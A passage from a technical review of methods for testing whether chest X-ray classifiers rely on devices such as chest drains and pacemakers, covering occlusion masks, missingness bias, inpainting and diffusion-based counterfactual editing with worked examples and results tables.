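Here C is the class, and I(A; B) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The left side is the total information the masked image gives about the class. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, and the second is the information in the mask's shape. The last term offsets the second if the fill conceals where the mask was. With a uniform fill, the last term is close to zero because the mask is easy to detect in the image. A small network that Rong and colleagues trained to spot the filled pixels made almost no errors.

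A mask over a chest drain leaks the drain's presence more directly, because only images with a drain receive a mask. Checking for a tube-shaped hole would therefore work exactly as well as checking for a tube. If a classifier's score stays the same after a tight mask, it may have ignored the drain, or it may be treating the hole as a drain, even if it has never seen such holes before.

Larger masks can leak information as well. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, covered findings that radiologists had marked with boxes and recorded how often correct answers changed. One system, an ordinary classifier built on the RAD-DINO encoder, changed only 1% of its correct answers when they blacked out the box around an enlarged heart. The classifier may have relied on something outside the box, or the mask may have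 revealed the heart's size, because a box drawn around an enlarged heart is itself large.

Widening a device mask blurs the outline of the device, but it covers more anatomy. On an image 224 pixels wide that shows 40 cm, each pixel is about 1.8 mm. Adding 10 pixels on each side of a 4-pixel drain gives a band about 43 mm wide, of which only one sixth is drain. This band could hide both the pleural line and all the air in a small pneumothorax. A wide mask around a pacemaker's wires can cover part of the heart's border, which a heart failure model may legitimately need. Because no single width avoids both problems, testers can report the drop at several widths. A drop that appears only once the mask reaches the pleural line is poor evidence that the model uses the drain.

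### Missingness bias

Covering pixels can change a network's predictions even if those pixels contained nothing relevant. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term missingness bias for systematic shifts in predictions caused by whatever replaces the missing pixels. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels in random order, most salient first, or least salient first.

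When randomly chosen black patches covered half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble a grid of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blackened first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with what was still visible.

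For ViT-S, they deleted the patches instead of painting over them. A vision transformer first converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, that also records the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so some can be deleted without changing the positions of the rest. ViT-S mostly kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. It was also much more stable than ResNet-50 when the patches were black, so part of this advantage comes from the architecture. Deleting the tokens reduced the bias further.

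The choice of fill also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues used LIME, which hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the outputs to estimate each region's importance. They ran it with eight fill colours, one for each combination of red, green and blue at zero or full strength, and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. ResNet-50's explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. When they removed the top-ranked regions, ResNet-50's predictions changed about equally fast whether the ranking came from its own explanation, another network's or chance. ViT-S's predictions changed fastest when the ranking came from its own explanation.

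Filling the masked area with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results similar to filling it with black. Blurring reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subject of a fully blurred photograph.

Their closest parallel to a device test used 21,634 photographs containing people. They covered the people, except where another object overlapped, and checked whether the model still reported the same other objects. ViT-S was more consistent than ResNet-50. However, some of ResNet-50's changes may have reflected real reliance on people, because a network can use a person as a cue for a tennis racket, much as a classifier can use a drain as a cue for pneumothorax. Without knowing how much each network relied on people, one can't tell how much of the difference was bias.

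These results all come from natural images, and most involve far more masking than a device requires. A drain 4 pixels wide and 160 long covers only 1.3% of a 224-pixel image, so the distortion may be much smaller. If the drain runs straight down one column of patches, a tester who deletes tokens must remove at least 10, and three quarters of the deleted area is not drain. Each token covers a patch almost 3 cm across on a 40 cm image, so token deletion has the same drawback as a wide mask. Only testers who can modify a transformer's code can use it.

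Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out between none and fifteen sixteenths of the patches in several kinds of medical image, including chest radiographs from the public CheXpert collection. They measured the resulting bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class frequencies that a vision transformer predicted on masked and on clean images, which is zero if the frequencies match. In their brain scan example, covering irrelevant regions changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. After they fine-tuned the network on masked images to remove the bias, the divergence was 0.0007 for brain scans but still 0.027 for chest radiographs.

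Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the outputs instead of retraining the network. They fit a linear formula that adjusts the logits on masked images to match the predictions on the clean originals, with separate versions for different amounts of masking. They report that this consistently reduced the bias. In a device test, fitting the formula on random masks would correct for the general effect of masking, but fitting it on device masks could cancel the effect the tester wants to measure, because the formula would then be fitted to restore the original predictions.

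### Masking the lungs, or everything else

Some researchers cover whole anatomical regions instead of devices. If a classifier still works without the lungs, it must be using something outside them. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tested this on 93,203 radiographs from PadChest, a public collection, with lung outlines that another network had drawn. They trained the same type of network on five versions of the images:

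1. the full image
2. the image without the lungs, cut along their outline
3. the image without the rectangle that encloses the lungs
4. only the lungs
5. only the rectangle

The networks learned to predict five findings, including pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). When the training and test images were masked in the same way, the AUROC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93. Even with the whole rectangle masked, the lowest AUROC for any finding was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the remaining strip of image contained information beyond these three facts.

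A radiology resident who read a sample of the masked images did far worse, identifying two of the 35 instances of the findings in the images without lungs. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which was still visible between the cut-out lungs. This suggests that the networks were using cues that doctors don't normally use for diagnosis, although the evidence comes from one reader and a small sample.

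For all five findings, the networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. For atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), effusion and pneumonia, their results on the precisely cut-out lungs were near or below chance. The lungs occupy less than half of a typical radiograph, so the images with only lungs contained more black. Missingness bias could therefore produce this ranking even if the networks had not learned to look outside the lungs.

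Above-chance accuracy without the lungs shows that the rest of the image contains information about the label, but it does not identify the source. Devices are one possible source, since pacemaker generators, monitor leads and the outer part of a chest drain all lie outside the lung outline. Others are heart size, body shape, arm position, printed text and differences between X-ray machines. The outline of the masked area is also informative, because it shows how large the lung was and whether fluid had changed its shape. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* states that an unbiased dataset should give an AUROC close to 0.5 once the lungs are removed. That standard is too strict for an enlarged heart or an effusion, whose signs lie partly outside the lungs.

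Studies of COVID-19 classifiers have explained the effects of removing parts of the image in different ways. In *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, retraining with the lungs removed barely changed a network's accuracy, and the researchers suspected that it was using clues to which dataset each image came from. In *MultiCOVID*, networks trained on whole images, on lungs alone and on everything except the lungs all reached accuracies between 67% and 74%. The researchers suspected that the networks were using oxygen tubes and intravenous catheters, and also noted that heart size could be a valid cue. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that cropping images to the lung region slightly lowered performance on British hospital data, and suggests the loss of printed annotations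 as a possible reason. Masking the lungs could not distinguish between these explanations because it left all the suspected cues in the image.

Sourget and colleagues also used SHAP to look for specific cues. SHAP covers many combinations of regions and gives each region a share of the change in the output. The region containing the pacemaker raised the score for an enlarged heart in one example image, and the heart itself raised it in another image that had no pacemaker. This is more direct evidence that the model uses the device than the accuracy figures are, because it comes from covering the pacemaker as well as other regions. However, the example is only illustrative, and it relies on the same kind of occlusion that can cause missingness bias.

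They expected cues from outside the lungs to be specific to one dataset, and tested the networks on a different public collection. Networks trained on images without lungs mostly scored close to 0.5 there. However, the new test images were unmasked, so the test can't separate the effect of a new dataset from the effect of lungs suddenly appearing. Networks trained on full images did not have this problem, but still reached only 0.56 for pneumothorax.

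### Retraining on masked images

One remedy for missingness bias is to train the network on masked images. Jain and colleagues retrained both of their networks with half the patches missing from each training image. After retraining, ResNet-50's predictions changed much less when they removed patches, and its LIME explanations became clearly better than random ones. Retraining made little difference to ViT-S. However, a retrained network has different weights, and it may have learned to rely on several cues because any one of them could be missing. A removal effect measured on it doesn't necessarily hold for the classifier that the hospital uses.

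Retraining with the device always covered changes the question even more, to whether the data allow the label to be predicted without the device. If a classifier relies entirely on drains, a tester could cover every drain, train a new copy and find that its accuracy is unchanged. The new copy may have learned to find the pleural line, which the original had no reason to use, so it would be wrong to conclude that the original ignored drains.

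The opposite error is also possible, because a new network can learn during training that drain-shaped holes accompany pneumothorax and then use the masks themselves to predict it. Rong and colleagues showed that filling the holes less visibly helps, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the results of such tests still depend on the geometry of the masks. Covering random tube-shaped strips in images without drains would weaken the link between hole and label, but testing the new network would still not test the old one.

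### A matched mask elsewhere in the image

A better way to test the original classifier is to estimate the effect of the hole itself and subtract it. The tester places a second mask of the same size, shape and fill on a part of the image without the device, and compares the two drops in the logit. Suppose an image has a logit of 2.0. Covering the drain lowers it by 1.2, to 0.8, and covering a matched strip of lung lowers it by 0.5, to 1.5. The difference of 0.7 is the part of the drop that depends on what the drain mask covered. This assumes that a hole has about the same effect in both places, which is more plausible as an average over many images than for any one of them.

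Where the second mask goes makes a large difference. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this on 452 cases, each a radiograph with one region that radiologists had marked as showing a finding. Some radiographs appeared in more than one case. Their masks covered findings and not devices, but the logic is the same. Three of the systems below are vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, and the fourth is the RAD-DINO classifier. The researchers covered the finding, then a same-sized region in the farthest corner, then one in an anatomically matched position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed:

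| System | Finding covered | Matched position covered | Corner covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

A corner of the image usually contains little anatomy, so covering it underestimates the effect of masking part of the chest. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the excess over the control fell from 7.7 percentage points with the corner mask to 4.0 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 8.0) with the mask at the matched position. A mirrored mask can instead overestimate the effect. Answers under the mirrored mask were least stable for oedema (fluid in the lungs), which often affects both sides, so the mask probably covered disease as well.

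For a pacemaker generator, a mask at the mirrored position on the other side of the upper chest is a reasonable control. This control is less suitable for a chest drain because the other lung usually has no pneumothorax. A mask over the drain may hide air and the pleural line, while the control mask hides only healthy lung. A strip parallel to the drain on the same side is a closer match if it covers a similar length of the pleural line. No placement is perfect, so testers can use several and report the range of results.

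If the score drops when a mask covers the device, the model responded to the replacement of that region with that fill. If matched masks cause clearly smaller drops, the model responded to the region's contents and not just to the presence of a hole. Those contents include the device and any tissue masked with it, and a matched mask cannot fully separate the two. The absence of a drop is even weaker evidence, because the hole may look like a drain or the fill may look like disease. Replacing the device with realistic lung would remove the hole, but the result would then depend on how accurately the software paints the missing tissue.

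## Erasing the device by inpainting

Inpainting fills a masked region with generated content that fits its surroundings, so the classifier receives an image that looks like an ordinary radiograph. But the original image does not clearly show the anatomy behind the device, so the software has to supply it.

### The steps and what can go wrong

A typical pipeline has six steps:

1. Detect any devices in the image.
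2. Segment them, which means marking the pixels they occupy.
3. Enlarge the resulting mask by a few pixels.
4. Fill the mask using the surrounding pixels.
5. Copy every pixel outside the mask back from the original.
6. Run the same classifier on both images.

If m is the mask and y is the inpainter's output, step 5 produces

x̂ = (1 − m) · x + m · y,

and the removal effect, measured on the logit, is s(x) − s(x̂).

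Detection errors affect which images enter the test. The unreliable drain labels that Pedersen and colleagues found came from a network trained only on images with a pneumothorax and then applied to images without one. A tester who relied on such labels would lose some patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, who are especially useful for exposing a shortcut. False detections also lead the software to erase normal anatomy. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that removes printed text. In 0.47% of images, jewellery or metal on clothing caused the tool to paint over part of the lungs as well.

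Segmentation is difficult because tubes are thin. Li, Girten and colleagues (2026), in *PCXR-Copilot*, trained several networks on 1,000 radiographs of children in cardiac intensive care, with a median of 19 devices per image. The best network reached a Dice score of 0.778. The Dice score is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. A mask 9 pixels wide that follows the whole tube but sits 2 pixels to one side would get this score. So would a mask that fits exactly but covers only 64% of the tube. Widening the masks by 2 pixels on each side would cover the whole tube in the first case but leave about a third of it visible in the second.

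In *LightRefine-PCXR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend enlarging the mask because thin masks often miss parts of long devices. An inpainter fills the masked area using the pixels around it, so if a pale rim of the device is left outside the mask, the filled area can show a faint tube. A wider mask prevents this but hides more lung.

Copying the original pixels back is necessary because some image generators redraw the whole picture. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to remove labels and other marks from 200 radiographs of children's hands while preserving the anatomy. They let it edit the whole image, and it also changed the bones, for example by fusing growth plates. The average error of a bone-age model rose from 6.3 months on the originals to 30.1 months on the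 edited images, and a sex classifier's AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.704. A tester who didn't check the bones could have concluded that both models relied on the labels.

The original and inpainted images can still differ outside the mask if the software resized only one of them. Li, Girten and colleagues measured an average difference there of 0.83 grey levels out of 255, which they attributed to resizing and compression. The original should therefore go through the same resizing before the classifier scores it.

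### How inpainters produce the fill

The simplest methods average nearby pixels. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *A novel approach to remove foreign objects from chest X-ray images*, used one called fast marching, which works inward from the edge of the mask. It sets each missing pixel p to a weighted average of the known pixels q within a chosen radius:

x_p = Σ_q w_pq x_q / Σ_q w_pq.

This works well across a few pixels of even lung, but it can't reconstruct a rib across a wide gap.

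Developers train other inpainters by hiding parts of intact images and comparing the output with the original. Convolutional inpainters pass information between neighbouring regions, layer by layer, until it reaches the gap. LaMa, a widely used one, also applies Fourier transforms, so a single layer can combine information from the whole image. Transformer inpainters such as MAT use attention to build the missing content from visible patches, including distant ones. Diffusion inpainters start with random noise in the gap and remove it step by step, guided by the surroundings, so different starting noise gives different fills.

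None of these methods recovers the anatomy behind the device. X-rays pass through a plastic drain, so the pixels it covers contain some information about the tissue behind it, but inpainters usually discard those pixels. The fill depends on the surrounding image and on what the network learned from its training images.

Sogancioglu, Belli and colleagues show how a convincing fill can be wrong in *Chest X-ray Inpainting with Deep Generative Models* (2018). They trained three inpainters on 1.2 million patches from about 60,000 radiographs labelled as normal. An experienced reader then tried to pick the unaltered image in each of 160 pairs of radiographs. For the most convincing inpainter, which combined convolutions with attention, the reader was right only 37% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

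They also hid 33 lung nodules and inpainted the gaps. As expected, the fills matched the originals less closely than in normal images, because the networks tended to paint healthy tissue where the nodules had been. *Context Encoding Chest X-rays* (2018) describes this behaviour as a way to reveal disease, since subtracting the healthy reconstruction from the original makes the abnormality stand out. In a device test, painting healthy tissue over disease removes evidence that the classifier may legitimately need.

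### A drain across the pleural line

The pleural line may be only a pixel or two wide. If the drain crosses it at a steep angle, the mask hides a short piece of the line and the inpainter may join the visible ends. If the drain runs nearly parallel to it, the mask can hide most of the line, along with a small pocket of air.

The inpainter's fill there depends on how common pneumothorax was in its training images. Suppose 1% of them showed pneumothorax, and the visible surroundings are ten times as likely in a patient with pneumothorax as in one without. The odds of pneumothorax are then 10 × 1/99, which is a probability of about 9%. A network that minimises squared error paints the average of the possible fills, which here is a line with about 9% of its normal contrast. A diffusion model that had learned the probabilities perfectly would draw the line in about 9 of every 100 attempts.

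For a patient with a drain, the starting probability should be much higher than 1%. In the Munich data described earlier, 63% of images with a chest tube showed a pneumothorax. With a starting probability of 63%, the same surroundings imply a 94% probability of pneumothorax. The inpainter can't make this adjustment if the mask hides the whole drain.

Erasing the pleural line along with the drain inflates the measured effect of removing the drain. Suppose a classifier's logit is −0.5, plus 1.0 if it detects a drain and 1.5 if it detects a pleural line. An image with both has a logit of 2.0. Erasing only the drain lowers the logit to 1.0, so the true effect is 1.0. If the inpainter also erases the line, the logit falls to −0.5 and the measured effect is 2.5. Even a classifier that ignored drains would show an effect of 1.5, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it used them. A plain mask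 also hides the line, but inpainting replaces it with apparently healthy lung.

Training on more patients with pneumothorax would help, but the inpainter might then learn to associate drains with disease. *RadEdit* (2023) describes a diffusion model that removed a chest drain along with the pneumothorax when prompted for a scan without disease, apparently because it had learned that they occur together. An inpainter with the same association might leave out the pleural line because no drain is visible.

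Inpainting could also make the classifier seem to rely on the drain less than it does. Sogancioglu and colleagues found that some inpainters extended an abnormality into the gap when part of it was visible outside the mask. A leftover edge of the drain could resemble a pleural line, and a blurred fill could resemble air because it lacks lung markings. Either could keep the pneumothorax score high after the drain is erased.

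### Retraining on cleaned images

Le and colleagues worked with smartphone photographs of radiographs from CheXphoto, a public collection. One network drew boxes around foreign objects, and a second outlined the object in each box. The software then filled the outlined areas by fast marching and merged the boxes back into the photograph. The targets were round, sickle-shaped or earbud-shaped objects lying at least partly over the lungs. The method didn't support large objects, so the study doesn't test pacemaker removal.

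The detector found 70% of the objects, and 76% of its detections were correct. But reviewers judged 428 of 501 images (85%) to be completely clean after inpainting. Both results can be right only if the missed objects were concentrated in a few images or the two evaluations used different standards.

Le and colleagues then took a separate set of 396 training and 122 test images, labelled normal or abnormal. They trained three types of network twice, once on the original images and once on the inpainted ones:

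| Network | Accuracy with original data | Accuracy with inpainted data |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 43.2% | 46.5% |
| ResNet50 | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 56.1% | 57.0% |

They call the improvement significant, but it amounts to one to five more correct answers on 122 images. Calling every image normal would have been right 54% of the time, a higher accuracy than VGG16 achieved with either dataset.

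Like retraining on masked images, this experiment tests whether cleaned data helps, not whether an existing model relies on the objects. To measure reliance, Le and colleagues would have had to take the network trained on the original images and run it on both versions of each test image.

### LightRefine and children's radiographs

Jiang and colleagues developed LightRefine to adapt existing inpainters to children's radiographs without retraining them. An unchanged inpainter B makes a first attempt y₀, and a smaller network R, the refiner, predicts a correction Δ:

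y₀ = B((1 − m) · x, m)

Δ = R(y₀, (1 − m) · x, m)

x̂ = (1 − m) · x + m · (y₀ + Δ).

The last line copies all unmasked pixels exactly, whatever the two networks produce. During training, the refiner learns to reduce pixel error inside the mask, and further penalties encourage continuous edges, smooth borders and realistic texture.

Radiographs with devices have no device-free originals to compare with the inpainted versions, so Jiang and colleagues started with device-free images and covered parts of them with device-shaped masks. The masks came from 942 images of children in intensive care. Because they knew what lay under the masks, they could measure the inpainting error. They report it as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/RMSE), where RMSE is the root-mean-square error in grey levels. Higher values are better, and an increase of 6 decibels (dB) means the error has halved.

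| Inpainter | Same collection: alone | Same collection: with LightRefine | Other collection: alone | Other collection: with LightRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMa (convolutional) | 41.23 dB | 43.73 dB | 40.39 dB | 42.14 dB |
| MAT (transformer) | 40.85 dB | 44.37 dB | 40.29 dB | 42.71 dB |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (diffusion) | 33.22 dB | 40.27 dB | 31.80 dB | 39.18 dB |

The refiner helped all three inpainters, including on a collection it had not trained on. However, these scores cover the whole image, and most of each image is copied exactly from the original. A PSNR of 43.73 dB corresponds to an error of about 1.7 grey levels across the image, but all of that error lies inside the mask. If the mask covers 2.7% of the image, the median area that devices occupied in the data of Li, Girten and colleagues, the error there is about 10 grey levels. An error that large could erase a faint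 pleural line, and losing a line only a few pixels long would hardly change the score.

The fill with the highest PSNR was not the most realistic. When Jiang and colleagues trained the refiner for LaMa only to reduce pixel error, it reached a PSNR of 44.61 dB but produced blurred tissue. Training with the full set of penalties gave sharper texture but a lower PSNR. Neither version is clearly safer for a pneumothorax test, because the blurred tissue may resemble air and the sharper texture may include invented lung markings.

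For real images with devices, Jiang and colleagues judged the results by eye, and some showed leftover pieces of device or invented patterns. They did not run a diagnostic classifier. The measured scores come from children without visible devices, who are probably less ill than those in intensive care, so accuracy on the tissue behind real devices may be lower.

Li, Girten and colleagues, whose work overlaps with this project, assessed inpainting indirectly on 1,000 images with real devices. After inpainting, the average difference in brightness between the device regions and nearby tissue fell from 29.3 to 9.6 grey levels. The remaining difference may come partly from traces of the device and partly from anatomy. For example, the wires that close the breastbone lie over bone. These measurements can show that a device has largely disappeared, but not that the tissue drawn in its place is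 correct.

### Tests of unchanged models

Few experiments erase devices and compare an unchanged model's output before and after. The closest, and one of the oldest, is *Foreign object detection and removal to improve automated analysis of chest radiographs* (2013), in which Hogeweg, Sánchez and colleagues removed buttons, clips, jewellery, pacemakers and wires, and applied a tuberculosis system that scored lung texture. Before removal, normal images with foreign objects scored about as high as diseased images. After removal, they scored about the same as normal images without objects, while diseased images still scored higher on average.

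This is good evidence that the objects, or their edges, raised the system's scores. The inpainting also left enough disease visible to separate the groups. But the averages combine pacemakers with buttons and jewellery, and a smooth fill could lower a texture score by itself. The system measured texture with older methods, so the result may not apply to current neural networks.

In a more recent test, Selby and colleagues trained a network on original radiographs to classify the direction of the X-ray beam. Its accuracy fell significantly when they inpainted the printed text, which they interpret as reliance on the text. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) uses a similar comparison to check whether inpainting has damaged features that a classifier uses to recognise the type of scan. That classifier was trained before artificial text was added to the images, so it could not have learned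 from the text, and a drop in performance after inpainting would point to damage. A drain classifier could have learned from the drains in its training images, so a drop in its score could come from either reliance on the drain or damage to other features.

Li, Girten and colleagues tested a fixed formula instead of a trained classifier. Their index of fluid in the lungs is the average brightness of the lungs, excluding the ribs. Its correlation with the share of lung covered by devices fell from 0.126 to 0.049 when they inpainted the devices. Some fall is unsurprising, because pale devices directly raise average brightness. The correlation shouldn't necessarily fall to zero, because children with more devices may really have more fluid in their lungs.

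### Inpainting compared with a plain mask

A good fill should reduce missingness bias and make the shape of the mask harder to detect. *Small metal artifact detection and inpainting in cardiac CT images* (2024) provides some evidence that the quality of the fill matters. Filling metal artefacts with a uniform value improved the performance of software that outlines parts of the heart, and inpainting them improved it much more. However, a plausible border helps with that task, whereas a device test needs the particular patient's anatomy.

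Inpainting is therefore most useful where the device hides little that the classifier needs. For a heart failure classifier, a pacemaker's generator is a better target than its wires because the generator lies away from the heart. For a pneumothorax classifier, testers can use images in which a radiologist has outlined the pleural line and the enlarged mask does not touch it. They can also ask radiologists who haven't seen the originals whether the inpainted images still show a pneumothorax. If the pneumothorax has disappeared from an image, the removal effect for that image does not measure how much the classifier relies on the drain.

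Inpainting each image several times gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on chance. When Matsuoka and colleagues edited each hand radiograph three times, the bone-age predictions for the same child had an average standard deviation of 8.8 months. But fills can agree closely and still be wrong, because an inpainter trained on normal lungs can erase the same pleural line every time. Even a correct fill may contain subtle traces of the generator that affect the classifier.

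## Generating the same radiograph with and without the device

Some image generators edit the whole radiograph and, unlike inpainters, don't need a mask from the user. The user specifies the change through a classifier that recognises the device, a written prompt, or a label such as "device: no". The result is a device counterfactual, ideally the same radiograph with only the device removed or added. Testers can therefore use one tool to measure both the removal effect and the insertion effect.

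These generators start from a noisy or compressed copy of the original, so the edit can preserve tissue that shows faintly through a plastic drain, but it can also leave traces of the drain. A generator that redraws the whole image may also alter anatomy far from the device.

### How FastDiME edits a radiograph

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) carried out the most complete test of this kind in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. Their image-editing method, FastDiME, combines a diffusion model with a classifier that detects the device, and does not use the diagnostic classifier under test. If it followed the gradient of a pneumothorax classifier instead, it would change whatever lowered the pneumothorax score, whether that was the drain or the lung.

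The software first mixes the original image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 when t is small and the image is almost clean, and falls towards 0 as t grows. For radiographs, FastDiME starts at step 160 of 400 and works back to step 0. The aim is to add enough noise to break up the device but not the overall shape of the chest.

At each step, a denoising network estimates the noise as ε̄. Solving the equation above for the clean image gives

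x̄_t = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̄) / √ᾱ_t.

This estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, so it is blurred at first and sharpens as the noise falls. Early estimates are also more sensitive to errors in the estimated noise. An error of 0.1 in that noise changes the pixel by 0.13 when ᾱ_t is 0.36, but by only 0.02 when ᾱ_t is 0.96.

FastDiME needs a clean estimate because the device classifier can't give meaningful gradients for a noisy image. An earlier method, DiME, obtained a clean image by running a full denoising pass inside every step, so its computation grew with the square of the number of steps. With FastDiME's estimate, computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. On 1,000 photographs of faces, DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes and FastDiME took 46 minutes. In the version of the paper published in 2024, Weng and colleagues argue that the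 substitution is sound because the estimate approaches the final clean image as the noise disappears. The gradients for the two images then also converge, provided the classifier's gradient is continuous.

The edit itself follows a gradient with three terms:

∇_CF = λ_c ∇L_c + λ_1 ∇L_1 + λ_p ∇L_perc.

L_c is the device classifier's loss for the desired answer, such as "no pacemaker". L_1 is the absolute difference between the estimate and the original, and L_perc measures their difference in the features of another network. For radiographs, Weng and colleagues set λ_c to 1, λ_1 to 50 and λ_p to 0, so the last term disappears. The software then draws the next, slightly less noisy image from a normal distribution:

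x_{t−1} ~ N(μ(x_t) − Σ(x_t) ∇_CF, Σ(x_t)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model would have used without guidance. The L_c term pushes the image towards one that the classifier labels as device-free, while the L_1 term keeps it close to the original.

The guidance weakens as the device classifier assigns a higher probability, q, to the desired answer. If the loss L_c is −log q, its derivative with respect to the classifier's logit has size 1 − q, which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only 0.01 when q is 0.99. An edit can therefore stall while a person can still see part of a pacemaker. Weng and colleagues attribute most failed edits to guidance stopping once the classifier's prediction has flipped.

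### A mask that the software derives

Devices usually occupy a small part of the image, so FastDiME also limits where changes can occur. It compares the current estimate with the original and marks the pixels that differ most:

M_t = δ(x̄_t, x₀)

x_t′ = M_t · x_t + (1 − M_t) · x_t^orig

x̄_t′ = M_t · x̄_t + (1 − M_t) · x₀.

Here x_t^orig is the original image with the amount of noise appropriate to step t. The function δ rescales the differences, keeps those above 0.15, and enlarges the marked area with a square 21 pixels wide. The software recomputes the mask at every step, starting halfway through the process, because the earlier estimates are so blurred that they would differ from the original almost everywhere.

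The mask controls where the image changes, but it doesn't confine the change to the device. The 21-pixel square adds about 10 pixels on each side of a drain, as in the wide occlusion mask described earlier, so the marked area could contain an entire small pneumothorax.

On the pacemaker images, the mask reduced the average L_1 distance between the edited and original images from 0.108 to 0.090, and it barely affected how far the device classifier's output moved. If the distance is averaged over pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, and a pacemaker with its wires covers 3% of the image, changing all of those pixels from white to black would contribute only 0.06. The edits therefore probably altered a good deal besides the pacemaker, even with the mask.

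*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) describes a more recent editor that replaces the binary mask with a learned gate. The system follows the unedited and edited images in parallel and blends them at every step. According to the paper, an edited image can satisfy the instruction even though a support device has moved, so making the requested change is not enough.

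### Why the device classifier saw only diseased patients

If pacemakers and enlarged hearts occur together in the training data, a pacemaker classifier may learn to treat heart size as a sign of a pacemaker. Editing the radiograph along the classifier's gradient toward "no pacemaker" would then shrink the heart as well as erase the device. The score for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) would fall, and the tester would attribute the whole fall to the pacemaker.

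Weng and colleagues therefore trained the device classifiers for radiographs only on patients with the disease. When every patient has cardiomegaly, it no longer helps predict who has a pacemaker, so the classifier is less likely to rely on the heart. They argue that an unbiased device classifier is often easier to train than an unbiased diagnostic one, because devices are easier to recognise than disease.

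Training the classifier only on patients with cardiomegaly removes the association between pacemakers and the disease label, but not every association with the disease itself. Among these patients, those with pacemakers may still have larger hearts, or more monitor leads and surgical wires. The classifier must also guide the insertion of pacemakers into images of patients without cardiomegaly, which it never saw in training.

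The diffusion model can introduce a bias of its own. If its training images show pacemakers mostly beside large hearts, it may redraw the heart whenever the mask includes part of it. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a generator can reproduce correlations from its training data, and rely on the diseased-only classifier and the mask to limit this bias.

### Testing the method on models with known bias

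Weng and colleagues tested whether FastDiME could detect reliance on devices by training classifiers with different amounts of built-in bias. One group predicted cardiomegaly in CheXpert images, with the pacemaker as the potential shortcut, and the other predicted pneumothorax in images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with the chest drain in that role. All were ResNet-18 networks, a small standard design, pretrained on everyday photographs.

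Each disease had three training sets. The device was present in 100% of positive cases and 0% of negative cases in the first set, 75% and 25% in the second, and 50% of both in the third. Each cardiomegaly set contained 1,395 images, and each pneumothorax set contained 2,771.

The two balanced test sets, of 388 and 1,728 images, each had equal numbers of images for the four combinations of disease and device. FastDiME removed the device from every test image that had one and inserted one into every image that didn't. Each change in the table is the original image's score minus the edited image's score.

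| Disease and device | Positive cases with device in training | AUROC, same bias as training | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, balanced with devices flipped | Mean absolute change | Mean signed change, device removed | Mean signed change, device inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.36 | +0.40 | −0.26 |
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.15 | +0.14 | −0.03 |
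| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.13 | +0.04 | −0.22 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.07 | +0.01 | −0.10 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Both columns report the original score minus the edited score. When FastDiME removes a device, this difference is the removal effect, so +0.40 means that the score fell by 0.40 without the pacemaker. When it inserts a device, the difference is the insertion effect with its sign reversed, so −0.26 means that the score rose by 0.26 with the pacemaker. A positive value for removal and a negative value for insertion both mean that the device raises the score.

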